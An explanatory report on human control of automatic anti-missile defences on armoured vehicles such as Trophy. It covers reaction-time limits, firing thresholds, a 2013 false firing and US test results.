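# Human control of automatic anti-missile defences on armoured vehicles

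## What active protection systems do and who uses them

An active protection system (APS) combines sensors, a computer and countermeasures on a tank or other armoured vehicle to stop an incoming rocket or missile before it hits. Many of these systems shoot at the incoming weapon within a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone in the vehicle to approve or cancel the shot. The crew decides beforehand whether to arm the system, and in which directions. Once armed, it can fire without further human action.

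During the 2014 war in Gaza, Hamas fighters fired a Kornet, a Russian guided anti-tank missile, at an Israeli Merkava tank. The tank's commander, Major Sapir, had his head out of the hatch, beside a launcher for Trophy, the tank's Israeli APS. He felt a "hot flash" on his face, much as if the main gun had fired. He did not realise that Trophy had fired and stopped the missile until his crew told him. Katherine Ziesing interviewed Sapir for Australian Defence Magazine while visiting Israel as a guest of Trophy's maker, Rafael. He told her that he did not know exactly how the system worked but was glad that it did.

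Sapir described a second engagement from the same war, in which several tanks stood outside a house in Gaza while their commanders met infantry indoors. The officers heard a loud bang and did not at first understand it. A tank commander outside radioed that a missile had flown over his head and that Trophy, on the tank next to his, had destroyed it about 15 metres from him. A crew member was on top of the tank when the system fired.

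None of these soldiers chose the target or the moment of firing, and those who learned of the shot from the noise could not have called it off. The system threw fragments into a space where their own people were sitting and standing. If they or their superiors exercised any control, it was by leaving the system armed in that place before the missile was launched. How much control that decision gives depends on what the crew can set and what they know when they set it.

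### The threat and the defence

Armies buy these systems to defend against two kinds of weapon. A rocket-propelled grenade (RPG) is an unguided rocket that one person fires from the shoulder. It is cheap and requires little training to use. An anti-tank guided missile steers towards its target and can reach it from several kilometres away. *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (Feickert, 2016), a briefing for the US Congress, cited a military estimate that 130 countries and various armed groups owned such missiles. Both weapons typically carry a shaped charge, an explosive that drives a narrow jet through armour.

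Armies have traditionally protected vehicles by adding armour. Since the 1980s they have also used reactive armour, explosive tiles that detonate when struck, disrupting the warhead's jet. Weight limits how much armour a tank can carry, because a heavier tank burns more fuel, wears out its suspension sooner and cannot use some roads. According to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *A shield that strikes back*, Trophy adds 820 kg to a 70-ton tank, while armour giving similar protection would add many tons.

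An APS can stop a weapon by hard kill or soft kill. Hard kill means striking the weapon with a projectile, fragments or blast. This can work without destroying the weapon, by knocking it off its angle or setting off its warhead too early. Soft kill uses smoke, jamming or decoy signals to make a guided weapon miss. US Army officials told Feickert that most guided missiles in use are highly susceptible to soft kill. But a jammer has to match the missile's guidance, so a radar jammer does nothing against a missile with an infrared tracker. RPGs have no guidance to disrupt, so an army that fears them needs hard kill. Human control is a more pressing question for hard kill than for soft kill, because the fragments and blast can injure civilians and soldiers on foot near the vehicle.

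A hard-kill system has four main parts:

- Sensors, usually small radars and sometimes infrared or ultraviolet detectors, pick up the approaching object. Trophy on the Merkava has four radars, one at each corner of the tank.
- A computer tracks the object, classifies it and predicts whether its path will enter the protected zone, the space around the vehicle that the system defends.
- A launcher fires the interceptor, the munition that meets the incoming weapon. Trophy's is a small blast of material resembling buckshot, as Hartman reported in *Anti-tank missile defense system stops attack on IDF tank*.
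- Controls and displays let the crew arm the system or hold it in standby, a state in which it may detect threats but may not fire. On Trophy they also show the crew afterwards where the shot came from.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" from detecting a target to firing at it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon engages without supervision.

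One South Korean sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, has all three as settings. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) report in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the manufacturer, DODAAM, first designed the gun to do everything on its own. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must type a password and then give the command to shoot. DODAAM says every customer now uses that mode.

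The crew of a vehicle with an active protection system (APS) cannot approve each interception, because the missile would arrive before they could respond. Whether they are in, on or out of the loop depends on the period considered. Over an afternoon's patrol they are on the loop, because they know that the system is armed and can switch it off. During a single interception they are in effect out of the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that people inside the vehicle can override the system or shut it down if something goes wrong, but also that an engagement is far too short for human authorisation or supervision. Both statements can be true only if the override applies to the next shot and not to the one already under way.

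An autonomous weapon is commonly defined as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. An armed hard-kill APS meets that definition. Unlike the sentry gun, which targets people, it targets munitions in flight. It is typical of existing weapons that can find and engage targets alone. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that most of these weapons are defensive, and that armies intend them to fire on their own only when people would be too slow.

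### From Drozd to Trophy

Research on active protection systems goes back to the 1950s. The Soviet Union developed the first operational system, Drozd, between 1977 and 1982, with simple radars on each side of the turret. Drozd covered only the forward 60 degrees, so the crew had to turn the turret to choose which side of the tank it protected. In Afghanistan it reportedly succeeded against RPGs 80 per cent of the time. Russia followed it with Arena, which Boulanin and Verbruggen illustrate on a T-80 tank, but demand stayed weak for decades, according to StrategyPage's *Armor* (2011).

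The United States spent those decades on projects that never reached its troops. In the late 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, worked on a small, cheap interceptor to protect vehicles from missiles and artillery. The Army then included an APS in its Future Combat System, a family of new vehicles that the Secretary of Defense cancelled in 2009.

Israel moved faster after the 2006 war in Lebanon, in which guided missiles hit about 50 Merkava tanks and penetrated about 20 of them, causing 23 crew casualties. The Israeli army declared Trophy operational in August 2009 and began equipping a battalion with it.

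Trophy made its first interception on 1 March 2011, near the fence around Gaza. The Israeli army said the attackers fired an anti-tank missile, while Reuters' *New defence system stops rocket strike on Israeli tank* (2011) reported a rocket-propelled grenade. An officer involved in the army's inquiry said the system had worked automatically and the soldiers "were not even sure" that anyone had fired a missile at them, according to DefenceTalk's *First anti tank missile interception for the Trophy system*. The crew had first trained with Trophy only three months earlier. In JNS's *We're supposed to be dead*, a Rafael executive recalls a recording of the crew's radio traffic in which the soldiers tell one another that they should have been killed.

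The army called Trophy's interception the first success of any such system in any country's forces, which is hard to reconcile with Drozd's reported record in Afghanistan. The brigade's commander said, when Trophy had made one interception, that his troops could take greater calculated risks on operations because the tank and crew were more secure.

Trophy's later record is much longer, though most of the figures come from its user, the Israeli military. The Israeli army had no confirmed tank losses in Gaza in 2014. An analyst whom Feickert quotes credited this partly to Trophy, partly to the vehicles' own armour and probably also to heavy Israeli fire on missile teams. Greenberg reported in *New Trophy deal expands defensive suite's Leopard 2 A8 tank user base* (2026) that the Israeli military estimates Trophy intercepted thousands of Kornets and RPGs, at a rate of 85 per cent, in the war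 that began in October 2023.

In SIPRI's survey, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted only 17 hard-kill models worldwide in 2017. Seven were in use, three were still in development, six had never been bought or used, and one had been retired. Nine countries produced or were developing such systems, with the widest variety coming from Israel and Russia. All 17 models were designed to detect, identify, track, select and engage incoming weapons without human intervention.

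In their survey, Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that little was known about the doctrines governing the use of these systems, which only Israel and Russia had clearly taken into combat. They also noted that Trophy, when mounted on a vehicle with no crew aboard, reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. Its designers apparently wanted someone to be able to switch it off at all times, even though that person could not have judged individual shots.

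### Users and orders in 2026

In 2017 the United States still had no active protection system in service, partly because the military feared that one could harm civilians and friendly troops near the vehicle. That year the US Army began a hurried trial of three foreign and domestic designs: Trophy on the Abrams tank, Iron Fist on the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle and Iron Curtain on the wheeled Stryker. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, followed the trial. In February 2018 the Defense Department announced that the Army would put Trophy on 261 Abrams tanks. Israel installs Trophy on every new Merkava Mark IV tank and every new Namer, a heavy troop carrier, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Historic ceremony in Germany marks the launch of the first Leopard tank*.

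Much of the recent growth has come from European orders for the German Leopard 2A8 tank, which carries Trophy as standard equipment. Germany, Norway, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Lithuania and Croatia have ordered it. EuroTrophy, a joint venture of Rafael, the Leopard's maker KNDS and General Dynamics European Land Systems, sells the Trophy system. Its contract for the last four countries is worth €330 million, as Fiorenza reported in *IAV 2026* (2026), although Greenberg gives €300 million. EuroTrophy's managing director, Dan Kalfus, expects about 200 tanks with the system for Germany and Norway together and another 200 for the other four, according to Breaking Defense's *After delivery of first tanks to Norway, EuroTrophy looks to wider European* (2026). Kalfus also said in January that customers had received over 2,000 Trophy systems for all vehicle types.

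Most of these European crews have not yet worked with the system. A German tank battalion was training with Trophy on an older Leopard version in January. Norway received the first two of its 54 tanks on 30 April 2026 and expects its first squadron to be operational from autumn 2027, according to Defence Blog's *Norway receives first Trophy-equipped Leopard 2A8 tanks* (2026). Because Trophy comes with every Leopard 2A8, an army that buys the tank also buys an automatic weapon, and its remaining decision is when crews may arm it.

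Turkey has developed its own system, Akkor, which it has installed on Leopard 2A4 tanks and plans to install on its new Altay, according to Shephard Media's *Active vehicle protection comes to the forefront as Trophy and Iron Fist*. Since 2015, Germany's Puma infantry fighting vehicle has carried MUSS, which uses only soft kill.

South Korea is a later adopter. According to Militarnyi's *South Korea Upgrades K2 Tanks with APS and C-UAS* (2026), the K2 tank was designed with room for an APS, but the production tanks lack a hard-kill system because of the cost. On 11 August 2026 the government approved a 3.43 trillion won ($2.43 billion) upgrade that will add a system to intercept missiles and drones, a jammer and a remotely controlled gun, according to The Korea Times (2026). The programme runs from 2028 to 2046, and the first upgraded tanks should enter service in 2033. South Korea already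 has its own hard-kill design, KAPS, and in September 2025 Rafael and the K2's manufacturer, Hyundai Rotem, agreed to work together on fitting Trophy to the K2 family.

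## Why a person cannot approve each shot

A hard-kill system can act only between the moment its sensors detect an incoming weapon and the moment that weapon passes the point where an interceptor could meet it. This interval is the time budget. The machine needs part of it, and anyone who had to approve the shot would have to manage with the rest:

time left for a person = (D − d) ÷ v − t

D is the distance at which the sensors detect the weapon, d is the distance from the vehicle at which the interceptor meets it, and v is the weapon's speed. The last term, t, is the time the system takes to track the weapon, decide whether to fire, launch the interceptor and get it to the meeting point. Evensen (2017) explains in *Modelling and implementation of a generic active protection system*, written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, that the time a system needs between detecting a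 projectile and stopping it determines which projectiles it can stop.

No sensor can detect a rocket before someone fires it, so D can never exceed the distance to the launcher. D is often much shorter. A 2017 survey of these systems on the armour blog Below the Turret Ring reports that Drozd detects projectiles at about 250 metres and that Arena starts to track them at 50 metres. Clutter and jamming can reduce D further. *Technical Challenges of the U.S. Army's Ground Combat Vehicle Program* (Kempinski and Murphy, 2012), a working paper for the Congressional Budget Office, notes that the longer a system takes to pick a projectile out of clutter or jamming, the less time it has to react.

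### How fast people respond

The quickest thing a person can do on purpose is to press a button when a light comes on. Psychologists call this a simple reaction. Francis Galton measured it in the nineteenth century and found times below 190 milliseconds (ms) in young people. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports that recent large studies have found considerably longer times, partly because computers add delays. Galton's figure is therefore a generous estimate for a tank crew.

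Approving a shot requires at least a choice between yes and no. *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions* describes an experiment in which people watched for a green arrow and pressed the left or right key to match it. Young adults took 365 ms on average and older adults 414 ms. The participants had nothing else to do, and these averages make them look better than they were, because they had to answer within half a second and their wrong answers did not count.

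A tank commander would be busy with something else when the alarm came, and would have to work out what it meant before deciding whether to fire. The closest measurement is in *Ageing modulates the effects of scene complexity on visual search*, which timed how long people in virtual environments took to select a target once their eyes were on it. Young adults needed 0.84 seconds in moderately cluttered scenes and 0.97 seconds in the most cluttered ones. Older adults needed 1.29 and 1.61 seconds. The participants knew what they were looking for and had already found it, so a commander surprised by a missile would probably be slower.

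### Three incoming weapons

Suppose someone fires an RPG at a tank from 100 metres. The rocket flies at about 300 metres per second, according to Breaking Defense. If the system detects it at once and can intercept it 10 metres from the tank, the time available is 90 ÷ 300, or 0.30 seconds. Below the Turret Ring reports that German army experts put Trophy's reaction time at 300 to 350 ms, so the machine alone needs all of that time. The 300 metres per second figure is close to the rocket's top speed, and the rocket may average less over a short flight. But even at half that speed, a person would have only about 0.3 seconds left, less than the young adults needed to choose between two arrow keys.

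Even a guided missile fired from 2 kilometres away would leave a person only 0.45 seconds to approve the shot if the radar had Drozd's range of 250 metres. The Kornet flies at about 320 metres per second, so it is in the air for more than six seconds, but the radar would not detect it for the first five and a half. The missile then needs 0.75 seconds to come within 10 metres of the tank, and the machine takes 0.30 seconds of that. The remaining time might be enough for a practised person waiting for the signal with a finger on each key, but not for someone who first had to understand the alarm.

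The time a person has to decide depends heavily on the weapon's speed. Evensen gives a range of 100 to 400 metres per second for modern anti-tank missiles, and the slowest would leave a person about two seconds under the same assumptions. Crews have dodged slow missiles, and Kempinski and Murphy consider evasive driving useful against early types such as the Soviet Sagger. Drones, which can be slower still, may also leave time for a decision. But the attacker chooses the weapon, so the crew has to set its system for fast ones too.

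Tanks also fire darts, long thin metal rods that pierce armour by their speed alone. They travel at 1,400 to 1,900 metres per second. At 1,500 metres per second, a dart that the radar detects at 250 metres is within 10 metres of the tank after 0.16 seconds, before a system with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds has fired. Evensen expected that a system able to stop darts would have only a few milliseconds to act, and knew of none in service in 2017. In 2021, after a presentation by Trophy's maker, Janes described the technology as still at an early stage, though users were keen to have it. A person would have less time to approve a shot against a dart than against any weapon these systems stop today.

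The table applies the formula to each case, assuming a machine that needs 0.30 seconds and intercepts the weapon 10 metres from the vehicle. It also includes a guided missile that a better radar detects at 400 metres.

| Incoming weapon | Detected at | Speed | Time budget | Left for a person | Slowest human response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPG from 100 m | 100 m | 300 m/s | 0.30 s | 0 | None |
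| Guided missile from 2 km | 250 m | 320 m/s | 0.75 s | 0.45 s | Choice between two keys (0.37 s) |
| Guided missile from 2 km, better radar | 400 m | 320 m/s | 1.22 s | 0.92 s | Selecting a target already in view (0.84 s) |
| Tank-gun dart from 1,500 m | 250 m | 1,500 m/s | 0.16 s | 0.14 s too little for the machine alone | None |

Sounding the alarm at detection, so that the commander could decide while the computer tracked the missile and the launcher turned towards it, would still leave too little time. At best, the commander would have the whole time budget less the interceptor's flight time. For the RPG this is at most 0.30 seconds, too short for a choice between two keys. For the missile detected at 250 metres it is at most 0.75 seconds, too short for selecting a target in a cluttered scene. The commander would also have to answer before the computer had established whether the weapon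 was going to hit the tank.

### The Budget Office's 400 metres

Kempinski and Murphy write that a system that reacts in 300 ms can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile is fired from at least 400 metres away. For an RPG-7, the most familiar type of RPG, the minimum is 30 to 100 metres, depending on the rocket's speed. If the system reacts in 0.5 ms, the minimum for both weapons is less than 10 metres. Later writers, including Boulanin and Verbruggen as well as Feickert, have repeated the missile figures.

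The figure of 400 metres is hard to derive. The minimum distance should equal the distance the weapon covers during the system's reaction time, plus the distance from the vehicle at which the interceptor meets it. A Kornet covers 96 metres in 300 ms, and Trophy meets its targets 10 to 30 metres out, so the minimum is between 106 and 126 metres. The fastest missile in Evensen's range raises it only to 150 metres. The same calculation for an RPG at 300 metres per second gives 100 metres, which matches the upper end of the Budget Office's range. A minimum of 400 metres would require a missile flying at more than 1,200 metres per second, slightly faster than an explosive shell from a tank gun.

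Some of the gap may arise because the 300 ms start only when the system has a firm track, and the missile covers extra ground before then. Large missiles also need to be intercepted farther out, because a damaged warhead can still pierce armour at close range. But 250 metres is a lot for these effects to explain, and the paper's text includes no calculation. The paper credits the chart behind the figures to an article by Haug and Wagner, citing a copy on the website of ADS, the Rheinmetall company that sells a system with a reaction time of about half a millisecond.

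Defense and Freedom's *Active Protection Suites (for AFV)* (2009) is a blog post that summarises an article on these systems by Haug, whom it describes as a long-serving procurement official at the German defence ministry. The summary mentions long minimum distances against tank shells and high-velocity missiles in particular. The 400 metres therefore probably applies to the fastest missiles, and Kempinski and Murphy's "typical" is doubtful.

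ADS has since given a lower figure for its competitors. Rheinmetall's *Reliable hard-kill protection with a minimal radar signature* (2018) puts the company's own minimum at under 10 metres, five to fifteen times less than for systems with launchers. That implies 50 to 150 metres for systems with launchers, the same range that Below the Turret Ring gives for Iron Fist against RPGs and most missiles. ADS has no reason to make its competitors look better than they are, so 150 metres is a safer figure than 400 for an ordinary guided missile.

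Kempinski and Murphy also describe the 0.5 ms system as "nearly 100 times faster" than the 300 ms one, but it is 600 times faster. The mistake is in their 2012 paper and was copied into a caption in Feickert's briefing for Congress. It does not affect the distances. A Kornet moves 16 centimetres in 0.5 ms, and about a metre in the 3 ms that a system 100 times faster would take.

The method also shows how much human approval would increase the minimum distance at which a system can stop a rocket. If a system that can stop an RPG fired from 100 metres had to wait another 0.365 seconds for someone to choose between two keys, it could stop only rockets fired from about 210 metres or more. If the person needed 0.84 seconds, the minimum would be about 350 metres. Germany once required a system called AWiSS to defeat shoulder-fired weapons from 75 metres, which leaves hardly enough time even without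 human approval.

### What faster systems give up

Armies and manufacturers rarely publish reaction times. The following figures come from Below the Turret Ring, which took them from manufacturers' claims and German estimates.

| System | Country | How it fires | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy | Israel | Turning launcher | 300–350 ms |
| Iron Fist | Israel | Turning launcher | 300–350 ms |
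| AWiSS | Germany | Turning launcher | 355 ms |
| KAPS | South Korea | Turning launcher | 200–300 ms |
| Quick Kill | United States | Small missile that rises and then turns | 350–400 ms |
| Drozd | Soviet Union | Fixed launchers | 350 ms |
| Arena-3 | Russia | Fixed launchers | 300 ms |
| ADS | Germany | Charges spread around the vehicle | 0.56 ms |

The South Korean figure may leave out the time for detection and tracking. The other systems with launchers have similar reaction times, and the mechanics of the launchers explain much of this. The AWiSS launcher turns at a little over 600 degrees per second, so a half-turn takes almost 0.3 seconds. Drozd had fixed launchers that did not need to turn, but it used an analogue computer and was no faster.

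No part of ADS has to turn to face the weapon, because its charges sit around the vehicle, each close to the place it protects. Radar gives a first warning when the weapon is 10 to 35 metres away, optical sensors take over at about 2 metres, and a directed blast meets the weapon about 1 metre from the vehicle. New Atlas also gives a reaction time of roughly half a millisecond. Army Technology reported a live test in which ADS stopped an RPG-7 fired from 18 metres away. At its top speed, the rocket covers that distance in about 0.06 seconds, a third of Galton's simple reaction time.

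Debris from a weapon stopped this late still strikes the vehicle. Rheinmetall's *StrikeShield Hard Kill Active Protection System (APS)*, a brochure for a current system of this kind, says the armour has to absorb it. The American Iron Curtain also waits until the last milliseconds, then fires straight down to cut the warhead apart. According to Breaking Defense, this prevented detonation in 80 per cent of tests; in the rest, the warhead detonated right beside the vehicle. Charges in fixed places also have trouble with a second rocket at the same spot. ADS overlaps its charges to deal with this, but can reportedly stop no more than three.

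Launchers keep the explosion farther from the armour and can aim at weapons from many directions, but they need a longer-range radar, which an enemy can detect. Rheinmetall says that a receiver must come within 350 metres to detect the ADS radar, but can detect competing radars from at least a hundred times as far away. Launchers can also run out of loaded rounds. Trophy has one round ready on each side and, judging by its maker's video, takes more than 1.5 seconds to load the next.

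In practice, a faster machine does not give a person more time, even though it makes t smaller. The designers of ADS, for example, used its speed to let the weapon come closer, with a weaker radar. An RPG that ADS detects at 35 metres reaches the meeting point in 0.11 seconds, which leaves a person less time than Trophy's longer-range radar does against a distant missile.

### Earlier warning and faster buttons

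At long distances, better radar could give a person time to approve each shot. If a radar detected the Kornet as it left its launcher 2 kilometres away, a person would have 5.9 seconds, enough to read a warning and press a button. In *Radar i APS-systemer*, Kvifte (2003) calculated for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that a fairly cheap radar could detect threats at 3,000 metres even in bad weather.

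That radar's resolution was too poor to show the commander whether one object was coming or several, and tracking required a more expensive radar at a higher frequency. The commander would have to approve a shot at an unidentified object that might miss the vehicle, or spend seconds waiting for better data. Jamming could remove the warning altogether. Kvifte found that a jammer travelling alongside the threat reduced the detection range to less than a metre.

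The *Collaborative Point Paper on Active Protection Systems* (2006), from the joint American and Canadian defence body NATIBO, describes a system in which the commander selects the countermeasure or a defensive manoeuvre against missiles at medium and long range. The system acts automatically against very fast missiles and against RPGs at short range. This was a planning concept from a time when neither country had such a system in service. It is physically feasible, and a commander may have information that the computer lacks, such as who is standing beside the tank. But the attacker chooses the range, so an army that wants protection from an RPG fired from across the street still needs a system that fires without waiting for a person's approval.

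A lookout or another vehicle can also warn the crew about a missile team before it fires. The crew can then shoot first, drive behind a wall or arm the system, but it cannot approve an interception because no missile has been launched yet.

Better controls would save very little time. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* measured delays of 11 ms in the screen and 7 ms in the mouse used for its experiments. If a crew's controls had the same delays, removing them completely would save the time an RPG takes to fly about 5 metres. Nearly all the rest of the delay comes from the person. An interface could reduce the task to a single light and a single button, which would bring the response time down towards 190 ms. But someone who presses the button whenever the light comes on is not judging whether to fire, so the machine could fire automatically with no loss of human judgement.

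A system with a cancel button would fire on time without waiting for approval, so a slow crew member would not leave the tank undefended. But cancelling a shot takes as long as approving one, because the crew member has to notice the alarm, understand it and conclude that the shot is wrong. If the interceptor left the launcher first, the button would have no effect. The army could make the system pause for objections, but for each second of pause, an RPG would have to be fired from 300 metres farther away for the system to stop it.

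## What the machine decides between detection and firing

Nobody in the vehicle can judge an individual shot in time, so engineers have to set the conditions for firing when they write the software. The computer applies those conditions to every object the sensors detect. It tracks the object, classifies it, predicts its path, chooses an interceptor and when to fire it, fires, and reports to the crew. At any step before firing, it can disregard the object. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that all the hard-kill systems in their survey work in roughly the same way, although their capabilities differ.

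### From an echo to a predicted path

Detection begins with a signal, usually a radar echo, which the computer has to pick out from the echoes of walls, trees and the ground. The computer then has the object's position and speed. The sensors can miss a weapon that comes from a direction they do not cover. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a 2016 report that the system then on Russia's T-14 tank could not protect it against missiles diving from above. The sensors can also pick up something harmless. Kempinski and Murphy cite the Sergeant York, an American anti-aircraft gun whose radar identified a latrine fan as a possible target during testing.

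The computer then links successive echoes into a track, which gives the object's speed and course. More echoes make the track more accurate, but an RPG flies 30 metres in each tenth of a second spent collecting them. Tracks also go wrong when two objects fly too close together for the radar to separate them, as with the cheap long-range radar that Kvifte studied.

Speed and path also determine how the computer classifies the object, much as in the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles. An APS should not fire every time someone shoots a rifle or a bird lands on the turret, as Breaking Defense explained after talking to an official at Rafael. Birds are easy to exclude because they are slow, but bullets are harder. A Kalashnikov bullet starts at about 700 metres per second, more than twice the speed of an RPG, but air resistance slows it to rocket speed within several hundred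 metres. Speed alone would not then distinguish it from a rocket, although a rocket is much larger and should return a stronger echo.

If the object looks like a threat, the computer predicts how close it will come. For an object flying in a straight line,

miss distance = R × sin θ

R is the object's distance from the vehicle, and θ is the angle between its course and the straight line to the vehicle. An error of one degree in the measured course moves the predicted path by 1.7 metres when the object is 100 metres away, and by 0.9 metres when it is 50 metres away. A tank is roughly 3.5 metres wide, so a small error at long range can make the computer predict a miss when the weapon will hit. Waiting improves the prediction but leaves less time to intercept. Designers can instead make the protected zone larger than the vehicle and accept that the system will fire at some weapons that would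 have missed. According to Kempinski and Murphy, most systems try to intercept anything whose predicted path enters the zone. A guided missile may still change course after the computer has made its prediction.

All of these inputs describe the moving object. In the published accounts of the sequence, no step checks who is near the vehicle, so a child standing in the path of the fragments would not stop the system from firing. The system also lets a rocket pass if its path does not enter the protected zone, even if it is heading for soldiers beside the tank.

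### Choosing and firing the interceptor

Once the computer has predicted a hit, it calculates a point away from the vehicle where an interceptor can meet the weapon, then works out when to launch. Both calculations depend on which launcher covers that direction and whether it has a round loaded. The timing has to be close to exact, because an RPG flies 3 metres in 10 milliseconds.

When several weapons arrive together, the computer must also rank them. Armies and manufacturers keep the rules secret, but Boulanin and Verbruggen think the rules probably combine the time until impact with the type of weapon. Press reports credited Afghanit, a newer Russian system, with tracking up to 40 ground targets and 25 aerial ones at once. Tracking that many is of little use if the launcher on the threatened side is empty or still turning.

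The interceptor can fail to go off, or strike the weapon without stopping its warhead from exploding. DOT&E cautions that the vehicle or its crew can be harmed even when an interception succeeds. The firing rule does not account for bystanders, so designers try to protect them through the choice of interceptor. The interceptors that Kempinski and Murphy describe range from fragmenting warheads the size of a 105 mm artillery shell to small shaped charges. The US Army once chose Quick Kill partly because it fires down towards the ground. The Rafael official told Breaking Defense that Trophy's interceptor is "a sniper shot" and that people nearby face a less than 1 per cent risk of harm. Rafael sells Trophy, and the article gives no data to support the figure.

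The computer's last step is to report. It has already reconstructed the weapon's path, so it can trace the path back to the shooter and send the location to the crew and other vehicles. According to Breaking Defense, Trophy sends a warning only when the computer has found a real threat. The crew therefore learns nothing about the objects the computer rejected, including any it nearly fired at. DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley* records that sergeants who tried Iron Fist for the US Army in 2022 wanted it to alert the crew to weapons that narrowly miss.

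### A missile left alone and a false firing

In March 2011, about three weeks after Trophy's first interception, fighters in Gaza fired an anti-tank missile at an Israeli tank that carried the system. Trophy calculated that the missile would narrowly miss and did not fire, Israel National News reported, but it showed the soldiers where the missile had come from. The soldiers fired back before the attackers could shoot again and critically injured one attacker.

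The report presented this as Trophy's second success, and it probably was. But an observer would also have seen a missile fly past and no interceptor launch if the system had failed to react. The best evidence that Trophy worked is that the soldiers received a location, which the computer could calculate only if it had tracked the missile. Such cases also make interception rates hard to interpret. The Israeli military's estimate of 85 per cent for the war that began in 2023 depends on whether missiles that Trophy rightly ignored count as failures, as successes or not at all.

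The opposite error occurred in northern Gaza in 2013, when a tank's Trophy fired toward a nearby Israeli military vehicle. The shot hit open ground and injured nobody, according to Zitun's *Gaza*. The army called it "a false operation". The brigade stopped its activity while technical teams examined the tank's systems.

Zitun, writing while the army was still investigating, reported that the vehicle had most likely been misidentified as hostile. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a rule based on speed and path, because an army vehicle seldom exceeds 20 metres per second and the slowest missiles in Evensen's range fly at 100. The radar may have measured a false speed, perhaps from a reflection, or something else may have triggered the shot while the vehicle was in the line of fire.

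US Army officials told Feickert that an incoming warhead might do far more damage to the surroundings than the small interceptor that stops it. This is a reasonable defence of firing at a real warhead. In a false firing there is no warhead, so all the danger to people nearby comes from the vehicle's own defences.

### The firing threshold

Radar measurements are never perfect, so designers have to choose how strong the evidence of an attack must be before the system fires. A looser threshold misses fewer threats but causes more false firings. The number of additional false firings depends on how often attacks occur.

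Suppose an army keeps 100 tanks on a quiet border for 100 days with their defence systems armed. Each system tracks 100 harmless objects a day, a million in all, and the tanks face ten real attacks. In a war, the same tanks would face 1,000. With a strict threshold, the systems fire at 90 per cent of real threats and one in 100,000 harmless objects. With a loose threshold, they fire at 99 per cent of real threats and one in 10,000 harmless objects. These rates are assumed for illustration.

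| Situation | Threshold | Real attacks | Firings at real threats | False firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet border | Strict | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Quiet border | Loose | 10 | 9.9 | 100 |
| War | Strict | 1,000 | 900 | 10 |
| War | Loose | 1,000 | 990 | 100 |

On the quiet border, the computer is wrong about only one harmless object in 100,000 with the strict threshold, but there are so many harmless objects that false firings still outnumber real ones. With these error rates, most firings are false whenever there is less than one attack for every 90,000 harmless objects.

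On the border, loosening the threshold adds 90 false firings and, on average, just under one extra shot at a real threat. In the war, it adds the same 90 false firings but 90 extra shots at real threats. A battle would also put more harmless objects in the air, such as bullets and fragments, but even with ten times as many, the strict threshold would cause only 100 false firings, compared with 900 firings at real threats.

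The right threshold also depends on the harm that each mistake does. Call the harm from a false firing F and the harm from missing a real threat M. Leaving aside any harm from a justified interception, firing is the better choice when the probability that the threat is real exceeds

F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a missile is 100 times as bad as firing at nothing, the system should fire at anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being a real threat. But the harm from a false firing is small in an empty field and large when soldiers are climbing out of the vehicle, since it could kill one of them. The sensors do not measure this difference. The crew can often see it, but they can act on it only beforehand, by deciding whether to leave the system armed.

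Breaking Defense writes that Trophy fires only if the threat is real and will "probably" hit. Read literally, "probably" would mean that the chance of a hit must be above 50 per cent, but the wording is a journalist's paraphrase, not a specification.

### Clutter, decoys and neighbouring vehicles

Clutter, the stray radar echoes from buildings, vehicles and terrain, can hide a rocket or look like one, so it increases both missed rockets and false firings. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better measurements, from a higher-resolution radar or an additional kind of sensor.

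A decoy needs only roughly the right speed and a path that enters the protected zone to exploit the computer's rule; it does not have to fool a person. Feickert describes a Russian launcher that fires a small decoy rocket a fraction of a second before the main one, so that the system uses its interceptor on the decoy. The computer could then apply its rule correctly, and the main rocket could still destroy the vehicle.

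A volley can defeat an active protection system without deceiving it, because the system can correctly classify every rocket as a threat and still run out of loaded rounds. Chechen fighters in Grozny fired RPGs in volleys to overwhelm the reactive armour on Russian tanks, and Kempinski and Murphy warned that attackers could use similar tactics against active protection.

If two protected tanks are side by side and a missile's path enters both protected zones, both systems may fire, using two rounds and throwing two sets of fragments when one round would have been enough. If the systems use radio to decide which one fires, a lost message could mean that neither does. In 2012 Kempinski and Murphy found that it was still unsettled how the vehicles would coordinate and whether their radars would jam one another. In 2016 Army officials told Feickert that they might have to limit the number of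 systems in one area.

*Armoured Fighting Vehicle Team Performance Prediction against Missile Attacks with Directed Energy* (2021) describes one possible arrangement, in which a vehicle that detects a missile assigns it to the nearest vehicle able to stop it. The paper derives a formula for the team's chance of survival but does not test whether real vehicles could exchange the necessary messages while an RPG is in flight.

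### What the US tests found

The most detailed public evidence on how well the sequence works comes from American tests. In an early series, following legislation for fiscal year 2008, DOT&E planned 147 shots at several foreign and domestic systems. Kempinski and Murphy report that 76 per cent of the planned shots involved a single RPG, 19 per cent involved two at once, and only 5 per cent, about seven shots, involved a guided missile. The tests included no enemy countermeasures and very little clutter, and more than a third of the planned shots never took place. DOT&E's director concluded that the systems had limited effectiveness and that none was fully ready for use.

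The Army's trial of 2017–18 put each of three systems through up to 50 live-fire events. About 70 per cent of these measured basic performance, and the rest took place in more realistic surroundings. The results differed widely:

- Trophy, on the Abrams, countered most of the threats in simple scenarios.
- Iron Curtain, on the Stryker, intercepted better than it had in tests in 2011 and 2014, but the Stryker's armour regularly suffered damage even when the interception succeeded. The Army also saw problems in low light and simulated rain.
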